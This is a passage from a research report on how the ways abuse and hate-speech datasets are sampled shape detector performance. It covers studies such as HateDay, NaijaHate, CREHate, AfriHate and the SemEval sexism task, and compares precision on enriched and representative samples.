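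| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 32% | 33.7% |
| Civil Comments | Contentious topics | 9.3% | 39% | 28.9% |
| Civil Comments | Only "Trump" | 13.6% | 39% | 38.9% |

The results support part of Wiegand and colleagues' account. In both sources, detectors recognised abuse less well in the samples on contentious topics. On Wikipedia, some of that drop could come from having fewer abusive examples to learn from. On Civil Comments, the topic sample had more abuse than the random one but F1 was still lower, so a lack of abusive examples doesn't fully explain the drop.

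The results did not support the rest of the account. Sampling by topic did not reduce the explicit share, which stayed about the same on Wikipedia and rose on Civil Comments. It also did not reliably raise the share of abuse. The source mattered more than the sampling strategy. With random sampling, F1 for the abusive class was 32 points higher on Wikipedia than on Civil Comments, while the two strategies differed by at most 14 points.

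Razo and Kübler conclude that F1 falls when the topic narrows to one word. Their results show this only for harmless comments, where F1 fell from 95.6% to 93.7%. F1 for abusive comments rose by 10 points, possibly because the "Trump" samples contained more abuse.

They also found that the share of abuse counted as explicit depends heavily on the lexicon. For the same random sample of Wikipedia comments, it was 64% with their own list, 80% with a longer list from Wiegand and colleagues, and 91% with the longest version of that list. The longest version also matched 77% of the harmless comments. The shares for the six datasets are therefore more reliable for ranking the datasets than for measuring how much of their abuse is explicit.

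This experiment tests sampling by topic words, not by account, page or place. Its topic list covered many subjects, whereas a list of hostile accounts may yield posts about only one. Because the researchers trained and tested within each sample, a false signal like "football" would have raised their detectors' scores instead of revealing the flaw.

### Training on one kind of abuse and testing on another

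*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests whether detectors carry over between explicit and implicit hate. Its method, CADET, tries to separate hateful intent from writing style. When trained on explicit hate, CADET reached an average macro F1 of 0.815 on implicit hate, 13% above the best rival method. When trained on implicit hate and tested on explicit hate, it averaged 0.885.

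In the same experiments, prompt-based detectors made opposite errors on implicit and explicit hate. On implicit hate, they found at least 99% of the hateful posts, but only about 70% of the posts they flagged were hateful. On explicit hate, at least 98% of the posts they flagged were hateful, but they found only 44% to 50% of the hateful posts. An F1 score alone does not distinguish these two kinds of error.

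Detectors can also do poorly when trained mostly on general insults and tested on attacks on groups. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT on the keyword-sampled OLID tweets. It scored a macro F1 of 0.795 on OLID's test set and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. MLMA was collected by searching for words that refer to identities, so it has hardly any swearing that isn't aimed at someone.

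About 88% of the English test posts in MLMA are offensive, so a detector that flagged every post would have a macro F1 of 0.47, higher than the trained model's score. The model's low score partly reflects this imbalance and the way the researchers mapped MLMA's labels to OLID's. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance matters more than the distance between languages.

### The groups researchers meant to cover

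*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets of hateful communication from papers published up to March 2022. For 64% of the datasets, the creators named at least one kind of target. The most common were race (38% of datasets), gender (35%), religion (32%), sexuality (22%) and political affiliation (19%). Few creators considered age, body image, social class or disability. The low figure for politics matters because political hate accounted for two thirds of the German hate speech in *HateDay*.

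One study of 15 widely cited datasets compared the groups in the researchers' definition of hate with the groups covered by their sampling or labelling. The two matched in only three datasets. In seven, the researchers named targets in their definition but took no steps to identify them in the data. In two, they added targets later. For example, one team studying hostility to immigrants found many attacks on politicians and began labelling those too. In the other three, they named no targets.

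Yu and colleagues then searched the hateful posts for words associated with 11 kinds of target. In datasets whose creators had named their targets, each category they hadn't named accounted for between 1% and 16% of the hateful posts. A detector trained on such data may learn unintended patterns. For example, if a dataset on hatred of women also contains many attacks on the left, the detector may flag left-wing opinions or criticism of them.

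The word search identified the right target in only 21 of the 33 posts the team checked by hand, and the team did not measure how many targets it missed. Attacks on age and body image were especially hard to find this way, so those categories are scarce partly because of the method.

Datasets with labelled targets contained more posts about the intended groups. The team suggests that labelling makes researchers pay attention to targets throughout the project. It is also possible that researchers who care enough to label a target search harder for posts that attack it.

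### How each method chooses the targets

Researchers who sample by keyword choose the targets when they write their keyword list, because a slur usually names a group. Yu and colleagues expect such datasets to capture the listed groups more precisely, and random samples to cover a wider range of groups.

A dataset sampled by user reflects the chosen users' preoccupations, such as Islam in the Waseem and Hovy data, so a detector trained on those tweets gets few examples of racism against Black or Asian people. Adding more tweets from the same accounts would mostly add examples of the same hostility.

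When a dataset is sampled by page, the page's subject largely determines who the abuse targets. Comments under celebrity videos include insults to individuals, and misogynistic subreddits include contempt for a whole group. A detector for a newspaper's comment section needs to recognize both, as well as attacks on whoever is in the news that week.

Location-based sampling captures local targets of abuse, such as the Fulani in Nigeria, but it can leave out groups that people there seldom mention. The data also reflects the country's politics at the time it was collected.

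A detector can also miss abuse because of how annotators label different targets. Yin and Zubiaga note that annotators of the 2017 keyword dataset tended to label racism and homophobia as hate speech but sexism as merely offensive. In both that dataset and the 2018 one, slurs about gender were more common in tweets labelled offensive than in those labelled hateful. A detector trained to find only the hateful class would therefore learn to miss much of the hostility to women, even though the tweets are in the data.

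### Five countries judge the same posts

Annotators in different countries can disagree about whether a post is hateful. To measure this, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts described in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They took 980 posts from an existing, mainly American collection. For the other 600, they asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa which groups were often attacked there and which hateful words people used. They searched for those words on Reddit and the YouTube channels of each country's news sites, and kept 150 posts per country.

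The local posts attacked groups that an American dataset would seldom include, such as Aboriginal and Lebanese people in the Australian posts, Malays and Filipinos in the Singaporean posts, and Boers and supporters of the Economic Freedom Fighters, a political party, in the South African posts.

Five people from each of these countries and from the United States labelled every post, and the majority in each country decided its label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

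Much of this disagreement is unrelated to nationality. When Lee and colleagues drew random groups of five annotators regardless of country, two such groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Country therefore accounts for about two percentage points of the average disagreement, and about seven for Singapore and South Africa. Some of that may come from recruitment, because the team hired the Singaporeans through a different service.

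Annotators agreed less often on posts from the four countries than on the American collection, 76% on average against 80%. The researchers read 400 of the disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common reason for disagreement, followed by annotators' own opinions on divisive subjects. Local annotators weren't always stricter. Australian and British annotators labelled a complaint about Malays' attitudes hateful, but Singaporeans did not.

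A model can reflect one country's view of abuse more than another's. The late-2023 version of GPT-4 matched American labels on 80.6% of posts and Singaporean labels on 74.7%. On posts where all five annotators in a country agreed, the figures were 95% and 87%, so unreliable labels don't fully explain the gap. Naming the country in the prompt made little difference. Newer models may do better, but developers can find out only by testing them against labels from each country.

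Differences between countries also affect whether training data in one language can help in another. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained Llama 3 8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. Each version scored a macro F1 of 75% to 96% on its own language. The Urdu version scored 85% on Hindi, matching the Hindi version. The English version scored 78% on French, 74% on Spanish and 69% on German, while the Bengali version scored 42% on German.

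Similarity between languages was the best predictor of successful transfer. From reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues suspect that shared cultural references also help. The Urdu and Hindi result can't show whether they do, because the two languages are closely related and their speakers also share many religious and political disputes.

### From one target to another

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested whether hate speech against one group resembles hate speech against another. They built separate collections for ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, and white people. They drew equal amounts of hate speech for each collection from the same four datasets, so that a change of target wouldn't also mean a change of source. They then trained a small version of BERT on one group's collection and tested it on the others.

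F1 for the hateful class often fell from over 70% on the target group used in training to under 40% on a different one. Detectors transferred better between groups in the same category, such as race, religion or gender, than across categories. They transferred especially badly from race or religion to gender and sexuality. Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because people who post hate often lump the two together, as with Muslims and Arabs.

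Yoder and colleagues also repeated some hateful posts to balance their sources. If they did this before splitting the data, copies in both the training and test sets would have raised the scores for matching groups and exaggerated the drop. Arango and colleagues found the same mistake in an earlier system. Duplication probably wouldn't explain a drop of over 30 points, or why the drop depends on the kind of group.

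Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) later compared the effect of the target with the effect of the search method in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*. They trained three simple classifiers on a dataset covering gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. Its tweets had been collected by searching Twitter for one sentence pattern, in which the name of a group is the subject of a negative verb, as in a claim that women fabricate symptoms. They then tested the classifiers on implicitly abusive tweets from AbuseEval, which have more varied sentences and attack many groups.

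| Classifier | Same dataset | AbuseEval tweets, all groups | Groups seen in training | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3% | 53.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Random forest | 70.6% | 51.3% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6% | 58.6% | 65.3% | 57.4% |

The classifiers' macro F1 was 15 to 21 points lower on the AbuseEval tweets than on the original dataset. They scored 2 to 8 points higher on groups they had seen in training than on other groups, but even on the familiar groups they scored 8 to 18 points lower than on the original dataset. The change of target therefore explains only part of the drop.

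Parent and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the sentence pattern. The new tweets weren't inherently harder, because F1 rose to between 65% and 71% after the researchers added some of them to the training data. But different people labelled the two datasets, so the added tweets would also have taught the classifiers how the AbuseEval annotators judged. The experiment shows that collecting training data by searching for one form of hate speech can limit a detector even on the groups the data covers, but it doesn't show how much of the loss the form alone caused.

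Page-based data produce a similar drop. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) collected 867 comments under Facebook posts about one controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer, and labelled 43.5% of them misogynistic. She trained BERT on posts from a Polish website, some harmless and others removed by moderators for harm of any kind. It scored a macro F1 of 0.875 on that site's posts and 0.568 on the Facebook comments. A second Polish model fell from 0.830 to 0.507.

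When Gajewska trained the two models on the Lewandowska comments instead, they scored about 0.75 and 0.76 on other comments from the same set. This suggests that examples of misogyny help, but the models may also have learned the details of one controversy. Two models trained to detect unsafe content scored 0.686 and 0.632 without training on the new comments, compared with 0.749 and 0.875 on the other site. Testing on misogynistic comments about a different woman would show how much of the gain from the new comments came from learning to recognize misogyny in general.

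### Which groups current detectors protect least

*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) measured what detectors miss for each target group. The test set contained hateful and harmless messages about seven groups, generated by prompting a language model. One detector, ToxDect, was trained on the 2018 boosted random sample, with some labels changed to reduce errors on African American English. The table shows recall for ToxDect, Perspective and the guard model Llama Guard 3.

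| Target | ToxDect | Perspective | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Black people | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Gay people | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| Immigrants | 36% | 58% | 79% |
| Trans people | 35% | 85% | 95% |
| Women | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Disabled people | 23% | 55% | 93% |

ToxDect missed three quarters of the hate aimed at women and disabled people. Jin and colleagues suspect that Founta and colleagues' 2018 data contain few attacks on the groups for which recall was low. They couldn't check, because the distribution of targets wasn't published. A boosted random sample can therefore lead a detector to miss abuse of some groups, even though the sample's makers didn't select posts by target.

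A detector can have high recall for attacks on a group and still confuse them with harmless messages about it. Of the messages about Black people that ToxDect flagged as hateful, 30% were not. In a separate test with 333 sentence templates, where only the name of the group changed, its scores for Black people averaged 0.34 above the median for the same sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every detector in the study scored sentences higher when they mentioned gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower when they mentioned women or disabled people.

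The detectors had more trouble with mild stereotypes than intense ones. They sometimes flagged posts that condemned hate, because those posts sounded angry or sad.

Llama Guard 3 did much better than the older detectors, but it still found fewer attacks on women and immigrants than on other groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that when the phrase "[GROUP] like you" mentioned women, language models classified it as aimed at one person and therefore not hate speech. When it mentioned trans people, they classified it as an attack on a group. In another pair, a model classified a murder threat against a woman as exaggerated frustration but the same threat against a trans person as hateful. More training examples of attacks on women might not correct this, because the models recognise the words but apply a narrower definition of hate speech to women.

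## How do these detectors perform on a representative sample of posts?

When researchers run detectors on random samples of tweets, most of the flagged tweets are harmless. This is partly because abusive tweets are rare in a random sample, which lowers the precision of any detector, however its makers chose the training posts.

### Why a score on an enriched dataset does not carry over

Let *p* be the prevalence of abuse, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. Of all posts, the detector correctly flags *r·p* and wrongly flags *f·(1 − p)*, so

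precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When only the proportions of abusive and harmless posts change, precision changes but recall and the false-positive rate do not. Recall depends only on the abusive posts, and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones. The table shows a detector that catches 80% of abuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts.

| Where it runs | Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
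|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's dataset | 35.3% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Random tweets from 2017, broad definition of abuse | 4% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Random tweets from 2022, hate speech including political hate | 0.7% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Random tweets from 2022, hate speech under Twitter's policy | 0.29% | 4% | 0.08 |

To reach 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.29%, the same detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 430 harmless posts. To reach 90%, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 3,900. Most enriched datasets are too small to check whether a detector meets these limits. A detector with four times the false-positive rate allowed for 90% precision would still have a better than one in three chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 harmless posts.

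The formula assumes that *r* and *f* are the same on ordinary traffic as on the enriched dataset, which they probably aren't. The harmless posts in an enriched dataset often contain slurs or come from heated arguments, so a detector may make fewer mistakes on ordinary harmless posts. It may also miss more of the abuse in ordinary traffic, because nobody selected that abuse for containing a familiar word. Researchers can measure both effects only by labelling a representative sample.

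### HateDay

The largest such samples come from one collection, described in *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023). Eighty researchers pooled their access to Twitter's programming interface and collected every public tweet from the 24 hours ending at 15:00 UTC on September 21, 2022, a total of 375 million. They fetched each second's tweets ten minutes after people posted them.

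For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets from this collection, 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 for each of four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). They compared detectors on these tweets, on academic test sets, and on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to test particular abilities. Average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic sets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

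A random ranking would score about the share of posts that are hateful, which is roughly two thirds in HateCheck, 31% in a typical English academic dataset and 0.7% in HateDay. The detectors therefore did about 13 times as well as chance on HateDay's random tweets, but only about 1.3 times as well on the other two datasets. They were fairly good at ranking hateful tweets above ordinary ones, but there were so many ordinary tweets that even a small share of errors outnumbered the hateful tweets.

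The targets also differed, since political hate is more common in HateDay than in academic datasets. A detector that had learned nothing about political hate could find at most about a third of the hateful German posts. But this can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the 2026 audit didn't count political hate and its best German detector still reached an average precision of only 12%.

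Perspective often did better on HateDay than detectors trained on academic datasets. The most likely reason is that its training data is broader. Jigsaw trained it on a very large number of comments from general discussion, while many academic detectors were trained on a few thousand posts that matched a search. Jigsaw hasn't released the training data, so outsiders can't test this explanation.

### The 2026 audit

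The 2026 audit is larger than HateDay, with 540,000 labelled tweets, but it isn't independent evidence because the two share a sample day and much of their labelling. For each of the 12 languages and countries, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. They scored detectors on the random tweets.

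The 706 hateful tweets in the eight language samples came from 702 accounts, so a detector could gain almost nothing by recognising an author, unlike with the Waseem and Hovy data.

The researchers tested up to five of the most downloaded open-source detectors for each language, along with Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without training any of them further. The table gives the average precision of the best detector in each sample, leaving out GPT-5.1, which produced no scores to rank.

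| Sample | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% |
| German | 74 | 12% |
| English | 58 | 11% |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% |
| India, in English | 167 | 28% |
| Kenya, in English | 59 | 10% |
| United States | 52 | 7% |
| Nigeria, in English | 51 | 5% |

Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, the three non-European languages, had the lowest scores. The share of hateful tweets in each language doesn't explain the differences. Turkish had the second-highest share but the lowest score, only about four times what a random ranking would get. Portuguese had the lowest share and the third-highest score. English, which has the most datasets, scored lower than French, Spanish, Portuguese and German. Small differences between languages mean little because each sample contains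 so few hateful tweets.

Perspective was the best detector in every sample except the American one. It will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will not be able to run it on new samples after that.

No detector combined high precision with high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 found most of the hate in the samples but also flagged many harmless tweets. Its prompt may have contributed to this, because it counted subtle or implicit negativity towards a group as hate and listed age and disability among the protected characteristics. The annotators used a narrower definition that covered incitement and direct attacks, and their list of groups included neither characteristic. GPT-5.1 also answered only yes or no for each tweet, so the researchers couldn't raise a threshold to make it stricter. Stronger models have appeared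 since, and this result is weak evidence of how they would perform with a prompt that matched the annotators' guidelines.

The researchers also read the harmless tweets that scored in the top 0.5%. Offensive tweets that attacked nobody's identity were the largest group, making up 38% of all tweets in that band. Others quoted hate without endorsing it, or depended on context or unusual spelling.

People found the boundary difficult too, so no detector could match their labels perfectly. All three annotators had called 103 of the 423 hateful tweets hateful. For another 169, only one annotator had, and the lead researcher's review settled the label.

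### Ranking works better than flagging

About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In an average language, a sample of 30,000 tweets contained 88 hateful ones, and about 44 of those were among the 960 tweets with the highest scores. A moderator who read those 960 tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with about one in 340 when reading at random.

This makes detectors useful for deciding what moderators read first. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranked tweets by hate score and early engagement. With the numbers of moderators the company reported in 2023, it would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Reaching a high level of protection would have required roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the detectors ranked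 Arabic hate less well.

Ranking by engagement helps because two thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, but it also leaves most of those tweets unread. With the reported staffing, moderators would have seen from about 1% of all hateful tweets in Spanish to 25% in German.

### Two ways of choosing training data, tested on Nigerian tweets

The audit tested existing detectors that had been trained on many different datasets. To measure the effect of the training posts, researchers need to train the same model on different collections and test each version on one representative sample. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) did this for Nigerian Twitter in *NaijaHate*.

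The researchers began with the timelines of 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria, finding new users through mentions by those they already had. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2007 to 2023. This combines user-based and location-based sampling, but the sample is too large for a small group of accounts to dominate. It still leaves out Nigerians who gave no location. The researchers then drew a random test sample of 30,000 tweets from this pool, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful and about 1.6% were offensive.

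They collected their training data in two ways:

- In the keyword set, they chose 1,607 tweets using 89 terms of abuse and the names of groups that are often attacked, such as the Igbo and the Fulani. About a third were hateful.
- In the active learning set, they trained a detector on the keyword set, ran it on 100 million tweets and labelled 100 of those it scored highly. They added these to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process 25 times. This gave 2,405 usable tweets, about a quarter of them hateful.

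Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword set contained none of the search words, compared with 72.5% in the active learning set and 94% in the random sample. A keyword search would therefore have missed almost all the hate that Nigerians posted. When the researchers cut the keyword and active learning sets to the same size and share of hate, detectors trained on the active learning set consistently did better on the random sample.

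The next table shows average precision for XLM-T, a language model pretrained on tweets in many languages, after training on four different datasets. Its last three rows show other systems for comparison.

| Detector | Training data | Held-back posts from the same dataset | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | HateXplain: American English posts from Twitter and Gab | 84.2% | 0.6% |
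| XLM-T | HERDPhobia: Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 62.0% | 3.3% |
| XLM-T | HSCodeMix: Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | 70.5% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate: both sets above | 79.0% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T, pretrained on Nigerian tweets | NaijaHate: both sets above | 83.4% | 33.7% |
| Perspective | Not public | not tested | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022 | None for this task | not tested | 3.1% |

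The version trained on American posts had the highest score on its own dataset and the lowest on Nigerian tweets. It misclassified a common Hausa greeting meaning "how are you", which contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur used in the United States. Training on Nigerian tweets about one subject didn't help much either. The HERDPhobia version, trained on hostility to herdsmen, did poorly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny.

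The detectors trained on NaijaHate usually ranked in the same order on held-back posts as on the random sample, but the differences between them were smaller on held-back posts. HateBERT, a model pretrained on abusive Reddit posts, scored 67.8% on held-back posts, and NaijaXLM-T scored 83.4%. On random tweets, HateBERT scored 7.6% and NaijaXLM-T scored 33.7%, more than four times as high.

Offensive tweets explain part of the drop from one test to the other. The random sample had ten offensive tweets for every hateful one, while the keyword set had about twice as many hateful tweets as offensive ones. If a detector caught 80% of hate, never flagged a neutral tweet and mistook one offensive tweet in ten for hate, its precision would be 94% on the keyword set and 44% on the random sample.

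NaijaXLM-T could not reach 50% for precision and recall at the same time. If moderators read the 1% of tweets it scored highest, they would see 60% of the hateful ones. That 1% was about 9,200 tweets a day in 2023, and one in ten would be hateful. To see 76% of the hateful tweets, they would have to read 10% of all tweets. The sample had only 49 hateful tweets, so the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

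The 2026 audit tested the published version of NaijaXLM-T on Nigerian tweets. Perspective beat it with an average precision of 5%, so NaijaXLM-T scored at most 5%, compared with 33.7% on its makers' own random sample. Prevalence was almost identical in the two samples (0.16% and 0.17%), so it can't explain the difference. The audit used Twitter's policy instead of the NaijaHate guidelines, and its Nigerian sample was in English and covered a single day. Each sample also contained only about 50 hateful tweets. A good result on one representative sample may therefore not hold on another, even in the same country.

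Combining evidence from several posts can make a weak detector more useful. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), a later experiment on Nigerian Twitter, looked for users who had posted, shared or liked at least two tweets that NaijaXLM-T scored above 0.9 and that a second model linked to an ethnic group. The researchers checked 50 of these users by hand, and about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. This is much higher than the precision for single tweets, but it doesn't show how many hateful users the rule missed.

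### How much of the drop comes from the choice of posts?

A random sample usually contains a smaller share of hateful posts than a detector's own dataset, is labeled under a different definition of hate, and covers different people and topics. All three differences can lower the detector's score, so the gap between its scores on the two datasets doesn't measure the effect of sampling by user, page or location.

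Prevalence alone can account for a large drop in precision. When moderators read the 1% of Nigerian tweets that NaijaXLM-T scores as most likely to be hateful, its recall is 60% and it wrongly flags about 0.9% of the tweets that aren't hateful, so its precision is about 10%. With the same recall and false-positive rate on a dataset that was 31% hateful, its precision would be about 97%.

Differences in definition matter less in *NaijaHate*, because the same annotators labelled the training tweets and the random sample under the same guidelines. NaijaXLM-T's average precision still fell from 83.4% to 33.7% on the random sample, so the fall must come from differences in the prevalence of hate speech and in the tweets themselves.

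The four versions of XLM-T give the best evidence that training data matters, since they share a model and a test sample. But their datasets differ in country, topic, size and definition, so the results don't isolate the effect of sampling. The fairer comparison, between the keyword and active learning sets, didn't include posts sampled by page or from lists of chosen accounts. Tonneau and colleagues show that a detector performs better when trained on a varied set of posts than on one drawn from a word list, but their results aren't enough to rank the sampling methods this report covers.

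### One day in 2022

HateDay and the audit cover a single day, more than four years ago. Pfeffer and colleagues found that hashtags about the protests in Iran after Mahsa Amini's death made up about a sixth of all uses of the 500 most popular hashtags that day. Brazil was 11 days from a presidential election, which may have affected the Portuguese sample. On another day, people would have argued about other things and attacked other groups. The audit's confidence intervals account for chance in which tweets were drawn from that day, but not for differences between days.

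The Nigerian samples suggest that the share of hateful tweets may change less over time than the topics do, since it was nearly the same in tweets spanning 16 years as in tweets from one day. However, both samples come from one country, and the same group led the labelling of both.

The collection also lacks tweets that disappeared within ten minutes. Tonneau and colleagues searched it for nine explicit calls to kill members of a group and found five real examples among 90 matches, so Twitter wasn't removing all of even the most obvious hate within that time. Elon Musk bought the company about five weeks after the sample day, and its staff, rules and users have changed since. The detectors could score higher or lower on X today, or on a platform where people write longer posts or mostly reply to videos.

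## How should researchers combine sources and correct for the skews?

Every sampling method misses some posts, but two methods rarely miss the same ones. Researchers can therefore cover more abuse by combining methods, and can correct part of the remaining skew if they know how each post entered the dataset.

### Requiring every condition or accepting any

Suppose a platform carries 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them abusive, and researchers have a list of insults and a list of hostile accounts. The table compares ways to use the two lists, with invented numbers.

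| Rule | Posts collected | Abusive | Abusive share | Abusive posts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed insult | 5,300 | 300 | 5.7% | 700 |
| Comes from a listed account | 4,200 | 200 | 4.8% | 800 |
| Meets both conditions | 590 | 90 | 15.3% | 910 |
| Meets either condition | 8,910 | 410 | 4.6% | 590 |

Requiring posts to both come from a listed account and contain an insult saves labelling, because annotators find an abusive post in about every 7 they read instead of every 22. But it also leaves out all abuse by people not on the list and all abuse that the listed accounts write without an insult. Accepting posts that meet either condition more than quadruples the amount of abuse that the sample can include.

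A sensible compromise is to require only the conditions that define the detector's target population. A project on Kenyan politics, for example, should apply a location filter to every post. It can then accept posts found through a word search, a list of pages or a random draw, because these methods only make abuse easier to find.

### The SemEval sexism dataset

*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 20,000 posts, half from Reddit and half from Gab, for a sexism-detection contest in the SemEval series of language-processing competitions.

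For Reddit, they listed 81 subreddits likely to contain sexism and kept the 24 with at least 100,000 comments, so that niche slang and topics would not dominate. They sorted these into four movements, including incels and men's rights activists, and drew 250,000 comments at random from each. For Gab, they drew a million posts at random from 34 million. They then used six techniques to select 10,000 entries from each platform's million.

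| Entries per platform | How the team chose them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Contain a sexist word |
| 1,000 | Contain a sexist word and a topic word such as "she" or "girl" |
| 1,000 | 100 from each decile of Perspective's toxicity scores |
| 1,000 | 100 from each decile of scores from a sexism detector trained on seven earlier datasets |
| 1,000 | The two detectors' scores differ by at least 0.8 |
| 5,000 | Combine topic words with other Perspective scores, such as "identity attack" |

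In the resulting dataset, 24% of the posts are sexist. Seven in ten posts had to contain a listed word, but the list includes words as common as "she" and "girl", so it excludes far fewer posts than a list of slurs would. The other 3,000 posts per platform could contain any words.

Kirk and colleagues think the varied sampling changed the errors that detectors make. In HatEval, the 2019 contest, 89% of the errors by the three best systems were false alarms. Among the 162 test posts that all ten of the best systems misjudged in 2023, 62% were sexist posts that they missed. The comparison is weak, because posts that all ten systems misjudged are unusually hard. HatEval also had a larger share of hateful posts, at 42%, and systems trained on a smaller share tend to flag fewer posts.

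The posts that all ten systems missed suggest which kinds of abuse are still hard to detect. They included about 17% of the posts that justified or denied discrimination, 12% of those expressing subtle animosity, 10% of threats and 7% of direct insults and demeaning remarks. The rate for threats is surprising, since people usually word them explicitly, but it is based on about nine posts.

Kirk and colleagues stored no information about users, to protect privacy. This ruled out user-based sampling, and it also means nobody can cap the posts per author or make a user-disjoint split. Drawing at random from large pools makes it unlikely that one author dominates the data, but outsiders can't check this.

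### AfriHate

Combining methods is harder across many languages, because a method that works in one may fail in another. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 African languages. Twitter's interface could identify only two of these, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched by keywords, hashtags, common function words, user handles and locations, and built its own program to identify the languages.

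Native speakers supplied some of the terms in the word lists, and social media influencers asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form. Even so, most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot were harmless, partly because a word's meaning can depend on the region. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

For eight languages, including Hausa, annotators first picked out tweets that looked abusive, and other annotators then labelled them. The first annotator's choice also counted as one of the four labels, so the judgement that put a tweet in the sample also helped decide its class.

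Native speakers collected the Twi and Kinyarwanda tweets by hand, using keywords and the profiles of public figures who often post abuse. For Nigerian Pidgin, the team relabelled the tweets marked hateful or offensive in *NaijaHate*. For Swahili, it used three earlier datasets, taking only the negative tweets from the one on sentiment.

The balance of classes varies enormously as a result.

| Language | Hateful | Abusive | Neutral | Neutral share |
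|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 443 | 3,278 | 180 | 5% |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 1,070 | 1,062 | 21% |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 1,146 | 2,308 | 49% |
| Hausa | 343 | 2,336 | 3,965 | 60% |
| Somali | 388 | 1,404 | 2,868 | 62% |

A detector that flagged every Twi tweet would have a precision of 95% on data like AfriHate's. AfriHate's figures don't show that Twi speakers are more abusive than Somali speakers, and a performance gap between the two languages' detectors could come from the sampling as easily as from the language. AfriHate also has too few neutral Twi tweets to train a detector to recognize ordinary Twi.

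### Matched harmless posts

Researchers usually correct such imbalance by adding harmless posts. But if the abusive tweets come from politicians' profiles and the harmless ones from a general search, a detector can tell them apart by subject or style. Matched harmless posts come from the same users, pages or places as the abusive ones, so those cues no longer predict the label.

The word *aboki* is an example of why researchers should collect harmless and abusive tweets from the same places. If they collected harmless tweets in the north and abusive ones in the south, a detector would learn to treat regional vocabulary as evidence of abuse. If they collected both kinds in both regions, the detector would have to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

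Matching fails when a source has almost no harmless posts, or when researchers haven't kept the information they need to match. Matching also removes only the cue that researchers matched on. Harmless posts from the same accounts may be about football while the abusive ones are about migrants, as the GermEval organisers found, so researchers may have to match by topic as well. A dataset made only of matched posts also contains nothing by people who never post abuse, although they write most of the posts that a platform-wide filter checks. Researchers can fill that gap by adding a random sample of ordinary posts.

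Researchers should also check what a borrowed dataset counts as harmless. In the SemEval data, at least 2,098 of the 15,146 posts labelled "not sexist" attack some other group. These posts are useful for teaching a detector to tell sexism from racism, but treating "not sexist" as "harmless" when training a general abuse detector would mislabel 14% of that class.

### Quotas by source

A quota fixes how many posts each source supplies, so a large forum can't crowd out a small one. Kirk and colleagues used quotas for the two platforms and for the four movements on Reddit.

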